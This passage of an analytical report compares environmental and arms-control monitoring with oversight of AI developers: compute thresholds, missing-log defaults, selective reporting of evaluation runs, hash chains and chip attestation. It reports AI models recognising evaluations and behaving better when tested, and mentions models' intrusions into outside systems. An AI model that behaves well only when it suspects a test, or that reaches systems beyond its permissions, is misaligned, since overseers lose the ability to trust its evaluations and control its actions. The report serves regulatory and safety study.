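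The developer would still choose which jobs to run and how to describe them. A receipt might prove that a chip ran a certain model for 1,000 hours without showing whether the answers went to customers or into a training set. Receipts also cover only the chips that produce them, so old chips would need new equipment or have to be counted and monitored in other ways.

This is the least mature of the checks. Petrie and colleagues are confident some version is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security, and several technical problems remain. In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the technology for end-to-end monitoring was not yet available. The published work describes designs, not a system that regulators could order in 2026. The cost would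 include the hardware and a secure supply chain for it. Every party would also have to be able to inspect the design.

### Is compute still a good measure of risk?

Supporters of compute thresholds point out that no other measure of a model is available as early, since developers can estimate compute before training but can evaluate the model's abilities only afterwards. Compute also requires chips, buildings and electricity, which outsiders can count. Errors in compute estimates are fairly small by the standards of AI measurement. The two ways of calculating compute give results that differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, whereas METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon differed by a factor of more than 20 depending on how METR scored cheating.

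Training compute has also long predicted how capable a model is. Erben and colleagues note that the compute used to train language models grew by eight orders of magnitude in a decade, and that the models became far more capable as it grew. With more compute, models get better at predicting text in a fairly regular way, but their improvement on any single skill is much less reliable.

Critics such as the researcher Sara Hooker argue that the relationship between training compute and capability is becoming less predictable, and that small models now often outperform larger ones. There is good evidence for this. In one experiment that Erben and colleagues cite, fine-tuning on high-quality synthetic data raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 45% to 68% with about 2% more training compute. Models can also work on a problem for longer after release, which improves their answers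 without adding to training compute. Distillation weakens the link further, because a small model can acquire abilities from a much larger one that took far more compute to train.

Erben and colleagues accept much of this criticism but still defend using the threshold to select the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer examination, though not to decide whether a model is dangerous. They suggest raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP because the present one covers older models that probably pose little systemic risk. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" and can designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model capable enough.

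This narrower use makes measurement accuracy less important for the largest developers. Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, used nearly four times the EU threshold, so no plausible error in estimating its hardware utilisation would have put it below. Accuracy matters more for companies near the threshold, and for models whose compute total depends heavily on synthetic data, distillation or reinforcement learning. Compute is also a weaker indicator of risk for these models than for others.

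As the link between training compute and performance weakens, one of the easiest outside checks also becomes less reliable. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators investigate models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, since their developers may have under-reported it. As training methods improve, more honest developers will have such models, and regulators will find it harder to tell an efficient developer from one that has under-reported.

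## Whether the measurements cover what the firm does

Accurate readings can still mislead a regulator if they cover only part of what the firm does. The firm may switch the instrument off when emissions are high, or fit it to one outlet while the pollution leaves through another. It may also pollute less than usual while the instrument is running.

The size of the error depends on how much is missing and how different it is. If a share m of days has no reading, and pollution on those days is higher by g on average, the recorded average is too low by

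m × g

Suppose an air monitor records an average of 14.5 µg/m³ (micrograms of particles per cubic metre of air), just under a limit of 15. If it misses 12% of days, and those days average 10 µg/m³ more than the recorded ones, the true average is 15.7 and the area is over the limit. If the missing days have the same average as the recorded ones, 14.5 is still correct. Counting the gaps can't distinguish these cases, so the regulator has to find out why the readings are missing.

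### Monitors that stop when bad air is forecast

The Jersey City monitor that stopped during the bridge closure delivered about a third fewer readings on pollution-alert days than it normally did. Mu and colleagues compared the week around each alert with quieter periods before and after, and found a drop of 10 percentage points. To see whether chance could explain the drop, they moved the 21 alerts to random dates and repeated the calculation 5,000 times. Only 1.4% of the random sets of dates produced a change as large as the real one.

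They ran the same test on 1,359 monitors in 167 counties. At the usual 5% threshold, about 68 would be flagged by chance alone. The test flagged 11.7%, or about 159, and the excess came from monitors that collected less data around alerts. This is good evidence that some monitors stop selectively, but up to about four in ten of those flagged could be there by chance, so a flag doesn't prove that a particular monitor does.

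Other patterns make an innocent explanation less likely. Fourteen metropolitan areas contained 60% of the flagged monitors. Phoenix had 23 flagged monitors out of 86 tested, while Chicago and Philadelphia had very few. Counties already violating federal standards were more likely to have flagged monitors. Models trained on weather data couldn't predict when readings would be missing, which makes it less likely that weather was both fouling the equipment and triggering alerts.

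Mu and colleagues also used nearby monitors and satellite data to estimate what the monitors would have recorded on the missing days. At the flagged sites, they estimated that fine-particle pollution was above 15 µg/m³, the annual limit at the time, on 23% of the missing days, and that these included more very polluted days than the recorded days did. At the other sites, pollution looked similar on missing and recorded days.

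State and local governments ran these monitors, so we can only infer that firms would do the same. That seems fair, since a firm also faces consequences for bad readings, and EPA officials told Mu and colleagues that they worry much more about companies than about states. But many firms work under stricter rules on missing data than the states do.

### Cleaner air on monitored days

A monitor can also run on schedule and still miss the worst pollution. From 2001 to 2013, 42% of American particle monitors took a reading only one day in six, because someone has to collect the filters and send them to a laboratory. Monitoring a site cost roughly $41,000 a year for daily readings and $21,000 for readings every sixth day. The EPA published the schedule a year at a time, so polluters and local officials knew the dates in advance.

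In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) studied air-monitoring sites that take readings only one day in six, using a NASA satellite that passes over at about 10:30 every morning. Over 13 years, the satellite detected 1.6% less particle pollution around these sites on monitored days than on unmonitored ones. The five unmonitored days didn't differ significantly from each other. The gap disappeared when a monitor was retired, and sites that took readings every day had no gap. In counties where recent pollution had been close to the limit, the gap was more than 7%.

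These gaps are small, but they apply to five days out of six, so a gap of about 1 µg/m³ can leave nearly as much pollution unrecorded as a gap of 10 µg/m³ on a few days. For example, if a county records 14.5 µg/m³ on monitored days and that is 7% below its level on other days, the other days average 15.6 and the true average is 15.4. This assumes that pollution at ground level differs by as much as the satellite measure, which covers the whole column of air above the site.

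The evidence on who reduced the pollution is less clear. Local governments were 10% more likely to issue air-quality warnings on monitored days, and these ask residents to drive less and avoid other polluting activities. Large gaps were also more common in places with many makers of wood products, which often run below capacity and so can easily shift production. This suggests that some firms took part, but a satellite image covering 10 kilometres by 10 can't identify individual factories. Random monitoring dates would have been much harder to exploit, but the EPA chose a fixed cycle because a random one costs more to administer.

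### Volkswagen's two sets of engine settings

Carmakers run most American emissions certification tests themselves, with the car on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds. From 2008, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose engine software could recognise the test. According to the EPA's notice of violation of September 2015, the software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. Nobody steers a car on rollers, and its speed follows the published pattern. When the inputs matched the test, the software ran the emission controls fully. On the road it used other settings, and the cars emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

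The laboratory instruments were accurate, and a regulator who repeated the test with its own equipment would have got the same passing result. Thompson and colleagues (2014), engineers at West Virginia University, put portable instruments in three diesel cars and measured the exhaust on ordinary roads, mostly in California. They also tested the cars on rollers. Both Volkswagens passed on the rollers, but on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, stayed at or below the limit on most routes, so the portable instruments or the roads were unlikely to explain the difference.

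Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled the cars in December 2014. California's regulator tested the repaired cars and found that they still emitted too much. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, while regulators were refusing to approve its 2016 models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, nearly half a million of them in the United States.

### Southern Water's missing samples

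In England, water companies sample their own treated sewage to check whether it meets the conditions of their permits. This scheme, called operator self-monitoring, dates from 2009, according to the environment department, Defra (2023). Staff at Southern Water, which ran 365 treatment works in the south-east, made sure that no treated sewage was flowing when a sample was due, and the visit then counted automatically as a pass. The company called this an "artificial no-flow" and judged it "highly probable" in 99 of 584 events, according to Utility Week's *Breakdown*.

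Southern Water discovered interference with its sampling because Ofwat, the economic regulator of the water companies, asked it for data (Ofwat, 2019). While collecting the data in November 2017, the company noticed serious irregularities. Its internal investigation found that employees, including senior managers, had deliberately prevented samples from being taken. The company had to restate its performance for 2010 to 2017. Ofwat set a penalty of £37.7 million and reduced it to £3 million after the company agreed to return about £123 million to customers. Most of that, £91.2 million, was for penalties the company had avoided by reporting false results.

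A separate criminal case against Southern Water concerned sewage that the samples would have missed even if staff had taken all of them. The samples were of treated sewage, but much of the pollution left the works untreated, through storm tanks that the company may use only when heavy rain brings in more than the works can handle. *Environment Agency -v- Southern Water Services Limited Sentencing Remarks* (Johnson, 2021) describes one works, at Eastchurch in Kent, whose permit required it to treat up to 219 litres per second before using the tanks. The flow monitor could measure only up to 200, so the company could never have used it to show that the works complied. A board across the inlet kept the flow lower still, possibly at 100 to 130 litres per second. Between 2010 and 2015 the tanks overflowed into the environment 257 times, for 1,177 hours, while the company consistently reported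 no spills.

A manager at Southern Water explained that the company concentrated on the treated sewage, saying that "end of pipe compliance… has always been king". The company pleaded guilty to offences involving 6,971 discharges across 17 sites. It blamed negligence, but the court found the failings deliberate, according to the government's press release, *Record £90m fine for Southern Water following EA prosecution*. The same judge sentenced the company again in July 2026 (Johnson, 2026, *Environment Agency v. Southern Water Services Limited Sentencing Remarks*).

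The government has decided to end operator self-monitoring but hasn't yet done so. It told UK Parliament of its intention after an independent review of the industry, and confirmed the policy in a white paper in January 2026. When an MP asked in March whether ministers had set an end date, Hardy (2026), in *Water*, replied for the environment department that it was working with regulators on how best to move to an "open, independently verified monitoring model". In November, the EFRA Committee of MPs, which scrutinises the department, was still waiting for the transition plan and the bill to reform the industry (*Reforming the water sector*, 2026). The bill had not appeared by 2 December, according to the Liberal Democrats' *DEFRA Secretary should resign if Govt fails to deliver the Water Bill*.

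Water UK, which represents the companies, wants the government to scrap the scheme because the public has no faith in it. The group also lists existing safeguards, such as not telling site staff in advance when samples will be taken. This makes it harder for staff to arrange for there to be no flow at sampling time, but it doesn't address sewage that leaves by another route.

### How Part 75 fills in missing hours

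A missing sample helped Southern Water because it counted as a pass. The American air-quality rules are also generous to the party that fails to measure. A county whose monitor misses more than 25% of its readings in a quarter becomes "unclassifiable", and Mu and colleagues report that the EPA in practice treats such a county as if it met the standard. (The EPA can still declare a breach if the few available readings are bad enough.)

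Part 75 instead requires a power plant to report a value for every hour it operates. When the monitor is down, the plant has to report a substitute value, which becomes less favorable to the plant as the share of operating hours with valid readings falls. That share is measured over roughly the past year of operation.

Suppose a plant normally emits SO₂ at 200 ppm, which amounts to one ton an hour, and its monitor fails for 30 hours. In the last 720 hours of valid readings, the 90th percentile was 230 ppm, the 95th was 245 ppm and the highest reading was 290 ppm. Given its fuel, the plant could plausibly emit at most 450 ppm.

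| Monitor's uptime | Substitute for the 30 missing hours | Concentration | SO₂ reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 90th percentile of recent readings | 230 ppm | 34.5 tons |
| 90% to 95% | 95th percentile of recent readings | 245 ppm | 36.8 tons |
| 80% to 90% | Highest recent reading | 290 ppm | 43.5 tons |
| Below 80% | Maximum potential concentration | 450 ppm | 67.5 tons |

The plant actually emitted about 30 tons, so it loses between 4.5 and 37.5 allowances for one breakdown. The EPA doesn't have to decide whether the breakdown was genuine. A plant that switches its monitor off to save allowances will usually lose some instead, while one that keeps it running loses few when something fails.

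The rules are milder for short gaps. If uptime is at least 95%, a gap of up to 24 hours is filled with the average of the hours just before and after it. A plant could in principle lose up to 438 hours of data a year this way and turn off its scrubber (the equipment that removes SO₂) each time. Part 75 therefore lets a plant with a scrubber use these milder values only if other records show that the scrubber was working properly during the gap.

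### A default for an AI developer's missing logs

An AI developer's records can have gaps too, and a regulator could decide in advance what to assume about them. This is easiest for training compute. The cluster in the earlier example has 10,000 chips and runs for 70 days at 40% utilisation, which gives 16.8 million chip-hours. A rule like the one in Part 75 might work as follows:

| Share of chip-hours logged | Utilisation assumed for the rest | Compute added to the total |
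|---|---|---|
| 98% | 40%, the average for the run | 4.8×10²³ FLOP |
| 92% | 45%, the highest daily figure on record | 2.2×10²⁴ FLOP |
| 80% | 100%, the theoretical peak | 1.2×10²⁵ FLOP |

The first adjustment, which treats the cluster as running at its peak during any missing hours, would barely change the total for a developer that had lost a few files. If a developer had lost a fifth of its logs, the missing hours alone would put it over the EU's threshold. The adjustment overstates the compute, since no cluster runs at its peak, but the developer could avoid this by keeping better logs.

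Missing evaluation results could follow a similar rule. Suppose a developer plans a test of 500 hacking tasks with a threshold of 22% solved. The model solves 100 tasks, but 25 others crash without a score. Dropping the crashed tasks gives 21.1%, below the threshold, while counting them as solved gives 25%, above it. Counting crashes as solved seems harsh, but the developer can rerun those tasks.

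Logs of what a model did inside the company are harder to replace, because no number can stand in for an unknown action. The default for missing logs would have to be something the developer must do. The developer might have to assume that the model used every permission it had during the unlogged period, check each system it could have reached, and change any passwords it could have seen. Without the records that revealed its models' three intrusions, Anthropic would have had to investigate every outside system the models could have contacted.

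These defaults work only if the regulator knows that data is missing. A power plant sells electricity, so other people know when it was running. But an AI developer could fail to log a job and never mention it. To detect this, the regulator would need a separate count of the hours the chips ran, for example from power use or cloud bills.

### Running several tests and reporting one

A developer can also leave gaps in the evidence by choosing which results to publish. Suppose a model solves 23% of the hacking tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points between runs, which is realistic for a coding agent. The developer could run the test several times and report only the lowest score.

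| Number of runs | Expected lowest score | Chance that it is below the 22% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.0% | 25% |
| 2 | 22.2% | 44% |
| 5 | 21.3% | 77% |
| 10 | 20.7% | 95% |

If scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the model's true average. A developer reporting only that run hasn't changed any score, and the report would pass a check against the run's transcript. The usual margin of error doesn't account for the selection, because it is valid only if nobody picked the run for its result. Averaging the five runs would have reduced the noise from 1.5 points to about 0.7 without introducing bias.

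The same method can also raise scores on public leaderboards, where developers want high results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Some developers could test many variants privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 in the months before it released Llama 4. To show that luck alone can help, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model and got two different scores. With 27 equally good variants, the highest score would be about two standard deviations too high.

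Meta's variants probably weren't equally good, and trying several versions before choosing one is ordinary product development. The organisation that runs the leaderboard also disputed parts of the analysis. But even when the best-scoring variant really is better, some of its lead will usually be luck, and readers can't estimate how much without knowing how many variants the developer tried. For a safety test, the developer could declare the number of runs before starting and report all of them. An outsider would still need a way to detect undeclared runs.

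### Testing one version and using another

Meta reached second place on Chatbot Arena in April 2025 with an "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation. The version that the public could download ranked about 32nd in the same voting.

Safety evaluators often test a version that differs from the final one, usually because outside tests have to finish before release, while the developer is still training the model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects examples from developers' and evaluators' reports. An AI model did the research and a person spot-checked it, so individual entries may contain mistakes. METR had seven days with an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before launch, and had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. The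 longest recent access was for GPT-5, which METR received four weeks before release. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods.

Further training after the test can change the result, either by teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests or by making it better at carrying them out. An evaluator could rerun a small set of tasks on the released version. If the scores differ by more than the normal variation between runs, the earlier report no longer describes the product.

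A developer may use a model internally before anyone outside the company tests it. Suppose employees start working with a new model on 1 March, outside evaluators receive it on 10 April, and the public gets it on 1 May. The evaluation may cover the public release well, but by the time it starts, the model has been writing code and running experiments inside the company for 40 days. California's law requires summaries of the risks from internal use every three months by default, so the first summary could arrive after the release.

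Testing a model before internal use would close this gap, but it would also delay the work that reveals many of the model's faults. Employees find these faults by using the model, and a developer can't easily run realistic tests of a coding agent without giving it realistic access. A short set of tests before the first internal use, with limited permissions until the full evaluation is complete, would cover more of the risk without stopping that work.

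### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise a laboratory, but a language model can learn to recognise an evaluation from its training data, which includes a great deal of text about AI tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would give the test the higher likelihood 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing.

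That experiment asked the models directly, but models also say unprompted that they might be in a test. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 with an automated system that plays out suspicious situations, the model said this in about 13% of transcripts. The share in which it suspected a test could be higher, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In February 2026, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw so much of this in Claude Opus 4.6 that it thought it would need further experiments to learn much about the model's real tendencies. Those experiments would have taken significant time, and Apollo gave no formal assessment.

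Recognising a test matters only if the model then behaves differently. Suppose a model goes through 1,000 scenarios, recognises 800 as tests and behaves well in all of them, but misbehaves in 4 of the other 200. The overall rate of misbehaviour is 0.4%, but in real use, where the model seldom suspects a test, the rate may be closer to the 2% found in those 200 scenarios. The evaluator can calculate the two rates only if it knows which scenarios the model recognised, and the model's remarks don't always show this.

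Anthropic tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognising tests by suppressing the patterns inside it that represent the idea of being tested. The model then misbehaved more often in some of the scenarios. This is some evidence that its good behaviour partly depended on recognising tests, although interfering with a model's internals can also have other effects.

A developer can mislead its regulator without intending to. It can run every test honestly and publish every result, and the regulator will still see a model that behaves better than the one customers use. Penalties for false statements won't deter an error that the developer doesn't know about. Repeating the test won't reveal the error either, just as a second laboratory test wouldn't have exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating.

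Examining what the model does in real work is the closest equivalent of driving the car on the road. Evaluators can copy real tasks into their tests, which makes the tests harder for the model to recognise, or they can review logs from ordinary use. Logs capture rare behaviour that a test of a few hundred scenarios would miss. But they exist only where the developer has recorded the work, and they stay on the developer's computers.

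## Custody of the data from sensor to regulator

A developer that logs its models' work accurately and completely can still mislead a regulator by changing the logs in the months before the regulator reads them. An oil company could likewise alter a pressure chart in its own filing cabinet. Secure custody therefore depends on authentication, which is proof that a record came from a stated instrument and that nobody has changed it since.

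Arms-control engineers had to solve this problem long before anyone regulated AI. To check that a country isn't testing nuclear weapons underground, other countries want seismometers on its territory, close to where it might test. The host country controls the land, the power supply and the communication lines, and it has a motive to suppress an incriminating signal. The host also has reason to distrust the other side, which could spy with the instruments, or fabricate a signal and accuse the host of cheating. Third countries that have to judge the dispute may trust neither side.

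Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, worked on this problem for nearly two decades. A 1988 Sandia paper, *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, concluded that one system could satisfy the host, the monitoring country and third parties at the same time. The paper dealt only with forgery, alteration and retransmission of the data, and assumed that the sensors themselves worked.

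### How test-ban stations authenticate their data

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 hasn't entered into force, but its monitoring stations already send data to the International Data Centre in Vienna. Institutions in the host countries generally run the stations.

The equipment at each station sits in a locked vault, cabinet or building with a switch that detects intrusion, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014). Seismic stations report the switch's state in the same data stream as their readings, so staff in Vienna can see that someone has opened the door. A later design for small sensors, from Sandia National Laboratories (2019), adds a case that destroys the sensor's secret key when it detects tampering. An intruder could still disable the sensor but couldn't use it to sign false data.

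The station uses its secret key to sign data digitally. Its equipment first calculates a hash of each block of data, a short code that changes unpredictably if anyone alters the block. It then combines the hash with the secret key, which never leaves the station, to produce a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the data, but can't use that key to make a new signature. If someone changes a single reading on the way to Vienna, the check fails.

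The equipment has to sign the data as close to the sensor as possible, because an attacker could feed a false signal into a cable between the sensor and the signing unit, and the unit would sign it as genuine. *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system*, by Crawford and Chadwick, describes a similar network built for an unnamed international organisation. Some of its detectors were deep underground or on the seabed, where signing at the exact point of collection was impractical.

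A valid signature also doesn't show that the data is complete or recent. A host could withhold an hour of readings, or resend a quiet hour from the week before with its original signature. The 2019 Sandia design includes a counter in every message so the recipient can detect both. If message 4,017 follows message 4,015, one is missing, and if 4,015 arrives twice, someone has resent it.

Signed data stays readable, so the host can inspect everything that leaves its territory and confirm that the instruments collect only what the treaty allows. Older safeguards systems mostly used a single secret key shared by the sensor and the monitoring party. The monitoring party could use that key to forge data as well as check it, so it couldn't prove to anyone else that a reading was real. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996) recommended public keys for treaties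 with many members, and signatures at all critical stations.

The 1988 paper proposed linking several authentication channels, each supplied by a different party, so that forging a reading would require every party's help. For example, if the host and the monitoring country each install a signing unit, and every reading carries both signatures, neither can forge a reading alone. The host also can't disown an awkward reading by leaking its own key and claiming that anybody could have made the signature, because the other country's signature would still be valid.

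### Sharing the keys

Anyone who checks a signature has to know that the public key belongs to the right station. If a host could substitute a key of its own, it could sign false data that would pass every check. Craft pointed out in *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System* that signatures therefore need a system for establishing trust in the keys. The test-ban organisation has a central authority that issues a certificate linking each public key to its station. The data centre in Vienna and the members' national data centres collect the certificates from a shared directory, so each country can check the signatures for itself.

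A dishonest official at the central authority could still certify a false key. In the network that Crawford and Chadwick describe, several people therefore have to approve each certificate, on the general principle that no one person controls any part of the system that others have to trust. The designers considered dividing a key mathematically among several people, but no practical method existed for the signature standard that many of the governments preferred, so they used an administrative rule instead. If the rule requires three approvals out of five, a cheating country has to corrupt three officials, but any three who refuse can also stop a new station from joining.

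The arrangement was expensive to organise. At least six contractors in different countries worked on the detailed specifications, and important steps required several people to be present. Regulators who check a company in their own country would have fewer parties to satisfy, so they could use a simpler version.

Test-ban stations also authenticate the commands they receive, including orders to calibrate an instrument, since a false order could interrupt the readings. If a block of data fails its signature check, the data centre doesn't use it to detect explosions. This rule prevents anyone from basing an accusation on forged data, but a host could exclude an hour of inconvenient data by corrupting its signatures. It couldn't do this secretly. Analysts also compare each station's signals with the rest of the network and look for sudden changes in its normal background.

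The system is in routine use. The CTBTO, the test-ban organisation, scheduled a course for April 2026 to teach station staff to generate keys and install certificates (*Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*).

### Instruments that the plant operator also uses

Many test-ban stations also belong to national or global earthquake networks, and their data has other uses, such as tsunami warning. Nuclear inspectors often want readings from equipment that a plant needs for its own work, such as the scales on which it weighs plutonium. Sharing the equipment saves money and space and avoids installing a second set of instruments in a radioactive area.

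The IAEA accepts joint use of equipment only if it can still reach its own conclusions about the plant. Its standard agreement with states lets inspectors check that instruments work and are properly calibrated, and make independent measurements. Before the agency authorises any equipment for safeguards, its own experts or an outside party must also study how someone could defeat it. The study assumes the attacker is the plant's operator, backed by the national government. Such an attacker is among the hardest to stop, because the operator owns the building, knows the equipment and has years to try.

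This assumption affects where the inspectors get their copy of the data. If the operator's computer reads the scales and forwards the readings, the inspectors have to trust that computer. If a sealed unit beside the scales signs each reading and sends it to both parties, the operator can use the data freely but can't change the inspectors' copy unnoticed. The inspectors still have to test the scales with their own weights, since badly adjusted scales would give wrong readings with valid signatures.

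An AI developer's cluster is also joint-use equipment, because the developer needs its usage records to schedule jobs and pay bills. With compute receipts, the chips would sign those records. Until such chips exist, a regulator could at least assume, as the IAEA does, that the operator might falsify the data, and ask an outside expert how the developer's administrators would falsify the logs.

### Sending Chinese cities' readings straight to the centre

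China is a good test of what happens when local officials lose custody of their data. City governments used to collect air-pollution readings and submit them to the central government, which didn't validate them but judged local officials partly by them. Officials could therefore improve their prospects by leaving out the worst days or reporting lower numbers.

From 2012, the central government automated the system in waves. Monitors began sending hourly readings to the central government and the public in real time, and software raised an alert when readings from neighbouring stations were inconsistent. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020) compared readings from 654 stations in 123 cities just before and after each city's changeover date. They reasoned that the air itself wouldn't suddenly get worse that day.

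Reported levels of PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) jumped by about 35 µg/m³, or 35% of the average level after automation. The American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022), which summarises the journal version, gives a smaller jump of 28.2 µg/m³, or roughly 30%.

New instruments can't explain the increase, because the cities kept the same equipment and method for PM10. Neither satellite measurements nor the weather showed a jump at the changeover. Cities might have chosen a convenient date, such as the start of a cleaner season, to disguise their earlier under-reporting, but the jump was even larger, at 57 µg/m³, in 84 cities that switched on the government's deadline.

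Officials had little to gain from altering the figures for pollutants other than PM10, which determined the official pollution index more than 90% of the time. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6%, and sulphur dioxide showed no statistically significant change. A fault in the old reporting system would probably have affected all three.

Under-reporting was common but far from universal. Greenstone and colleagues could analyse 74 cities individually, and found a statistically significant jump in 33 of them. Poorer and more polluted cities tended to have larger jumps. In the other 41, local officials may have reported honestly all along, or their manipulation may have been too small to detect.

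Many cities in the study stopped reporting for more than two months while they installed equipment, so a comparison around the changeover date is unreliable for any one of these cities. Automation also combined several changes, including real-time transmission, automatic comparison between stations and stricter rules on missing data. The study found that the stricter rules alone didn't produce the jump, but its results can't show how much each of the other changes contributed.

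Officials who can no longer change the numbers can still influence what the monitors measure. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring*, used satellite data to compare pollution near the automated monitors with pollution farther away. Pollution fell 3.2% near the monitors relative to the other areas because local governments concentrated their efforts there. As a result, genuine readings made the city as a whole look slightly cleaner than it was.

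### Auditing the monitors that Chinese plants run

China's industrial plants own the instruments in their chimneys, unlike the city monitors, which belonged to governments. Dialogue Earth's *People power monitoring pollution in China* explains that major polluters must install and maintain this equipment, either themselves or through a contractor, and connect it to the environment ministry's online platform. The regulator gets the readings directly, but the plant has physical access to the instrument that produces them.

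*Monitoring by Monitoring* (2026), in the *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management*, examined the effects of a data quality control system, with third-party auditing, that the government added to the plants' emission monitors. Manipulation fell significantly. Reported emissions rose as the data became more authentic, which suggests that plants had been under-reporting substantially. Emissions then declined, and air quality in the surrounding area improved.

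The order of events supports the explanation that plants first reported more of their pollution and then reduced it. The improvement in the surrounding air is especially useful evidence, since falsifying readings in a new way would not have made the air cleaner. But the study can't count manipulation that the new system also missed. It also evaluates the auditing and the technical system together, so another country can't tell from it how well auditors would do without that system.

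The two Chinese studies concern different parts of the data's path. Real-time transmission stopped city officials from altering readings after the monitor had produced them. The plants already had a direct connection, but someone still needed to check their instruments.

Plants can still manipulate their monitors, according to the Becker Friedman Institute, an economics research centre at the University of Chicago. The central government monitors more than 30,000 plants, and local governments monitor more than 200,000. Researchers are now studying the randomised introduction of a device that detects manipulation. Randomisation should give stronger evidence of cause and effect than comparing plants before and after a policy change.

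### Logs that reveal later changes

AI developers' records are mostly files on ordinary computers, and an administrator can edit them without leaving a visible trace. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. Each new log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so the latest hash depends on every earlier entry.

In a toy version of this method, a developer logs the chip-hours its cluster uses each day, in thousands. To get the day's check code, it adds the previous day's code to the new figure, squares the sum and keeps the last three digits. Monday's figure is 236 and there is no earlier code, so 236² = 55,696 gives the code 696. Tuesday's figure is 240, so (696 + 240)² = 876,096 gives 096.

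| Day | Original entry | Original code | Altered entry | Code after the alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 236 | 696 | 236 | 696 |
| Tuesday | 240 | 096 | 140 | 896 |
| Wednesday | 231 | 929 | 231 | 129 |
| Thursday | 238 | 889 | 238 | 689 |

On Thursday evening the developer sends the code 889 to a third party, such as the regulator. A month later the developer decides to hide 100,000 of Tuesday's chip-hours. It can recalculate all the later codes so that the altered log looks consistent, but the log then ends in 689 instead of 889, so an inspector who has the original code can see that someone changed an entry.

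With only three digits, the developer could find another set of false entries that happened to end in 889. Real hash functions prevent this by producing much longer codes. SHA-256, a common one, has about 10⁷⁷ possible outputs, and nobody knows a practical way to find two logs with the same one. The third party also learns almost nothing from the hash itself, so the developer can deposit it without revealing its work. (Someone could guess a short entry such as "240" and test the guess against the hash, so a careful system adds a random number to each entry.)

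The protection starts only when the hash leaves the developer's control. If the developer deposits a hash every Thursday, it can rewrite Friday's entries for almost a week. Daily deposits would take little extra effort and would reduce that time to a day. The developer could also keep two versions of the log and give the hash of one to the regulator and the other to an auditor, so the regulator and auditor should compare hashes.

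A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the developer wrote it, or reveal a job that nobody logged. If the cluster used 240,000 chip-hours on Tuesday and the software recorded 140,000, the chain would preserve the false figure. Aghorn's faked pressure charts could have gone into a hash chain the day someone drew them, and every later check would have confirmed that they were unchanged.

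This is still useful to a regulator because many people decide to falsify a record only after they learn that it matters, such as after an accident or when an investigator calls. By then, a developer can no longer change a properly deposited log unnoticed. Anthropic found its models' intrusions by searching records that were months old, and an outside reviewer with the matching hashes could have confirmed that they were the originals.

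### Signed statements from secure chips

Attestation goes further by connecting a result to the calculation that produced it. An attestation is a chip's signed statement about which program it ran on which data. Some chips can set aside a protected area of memory, called an enclave, that even the computer's owner can't normally read or alter. The chip hashes the program loaded into the enclave and signs a statement that includes the hash.

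An evaluation in an enclave could work as follows. The developer and the evaluator agree on a test program and inspect its code. The developer then supplies its model and the evaluator supplies the questions, both encrypted. Each releases its decryption key only after the chip has attested that the enclave holds the agreed program. The program runs the test and outputs a score with hashes of the model and the questions, and the chip signs the output. The developer never sees the questions, the evaluator never sees the model's parameters, and neither can change the score afterwards.

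Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype of this kind, called *Attestable Audits*, and used it to run standard benchmarks on a version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. The main drawback was speed. The prototype used ordinary processors, which run language models far more slowly than AI chips do, so the method suited a small model and short tests. Testing a frontier model on long tasks would need enclaves that extend across many AI chips. Some recent AI chips have a secure mode, but a coding agent's tools and test computers would also need to be inside the protected system, or the evaluator would have to trust whoever ran them.

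Attestation could also help detect when a developer tests one version of a model and releases another. If the hash of the tested model matches the hash of the released one, the two models are identical. If the hashes differ, the model has changed, but the hashes can't show whether the change matters. A developer that keeps its model private would also have to attest to the version it serves to customers.

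An attested score can still be misleading. The chip would sign a result even if the test harness were poor, and a developer could run an attested test ten times and publish only the lowest score. Depositing every attestation in a hash-chained log would expose this selective publication, as long as the test program released no score until the deposit was made. Anyone who relies on attestation also has to trust the company that designed the chip and its signing keys.

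### Who holds the test questions

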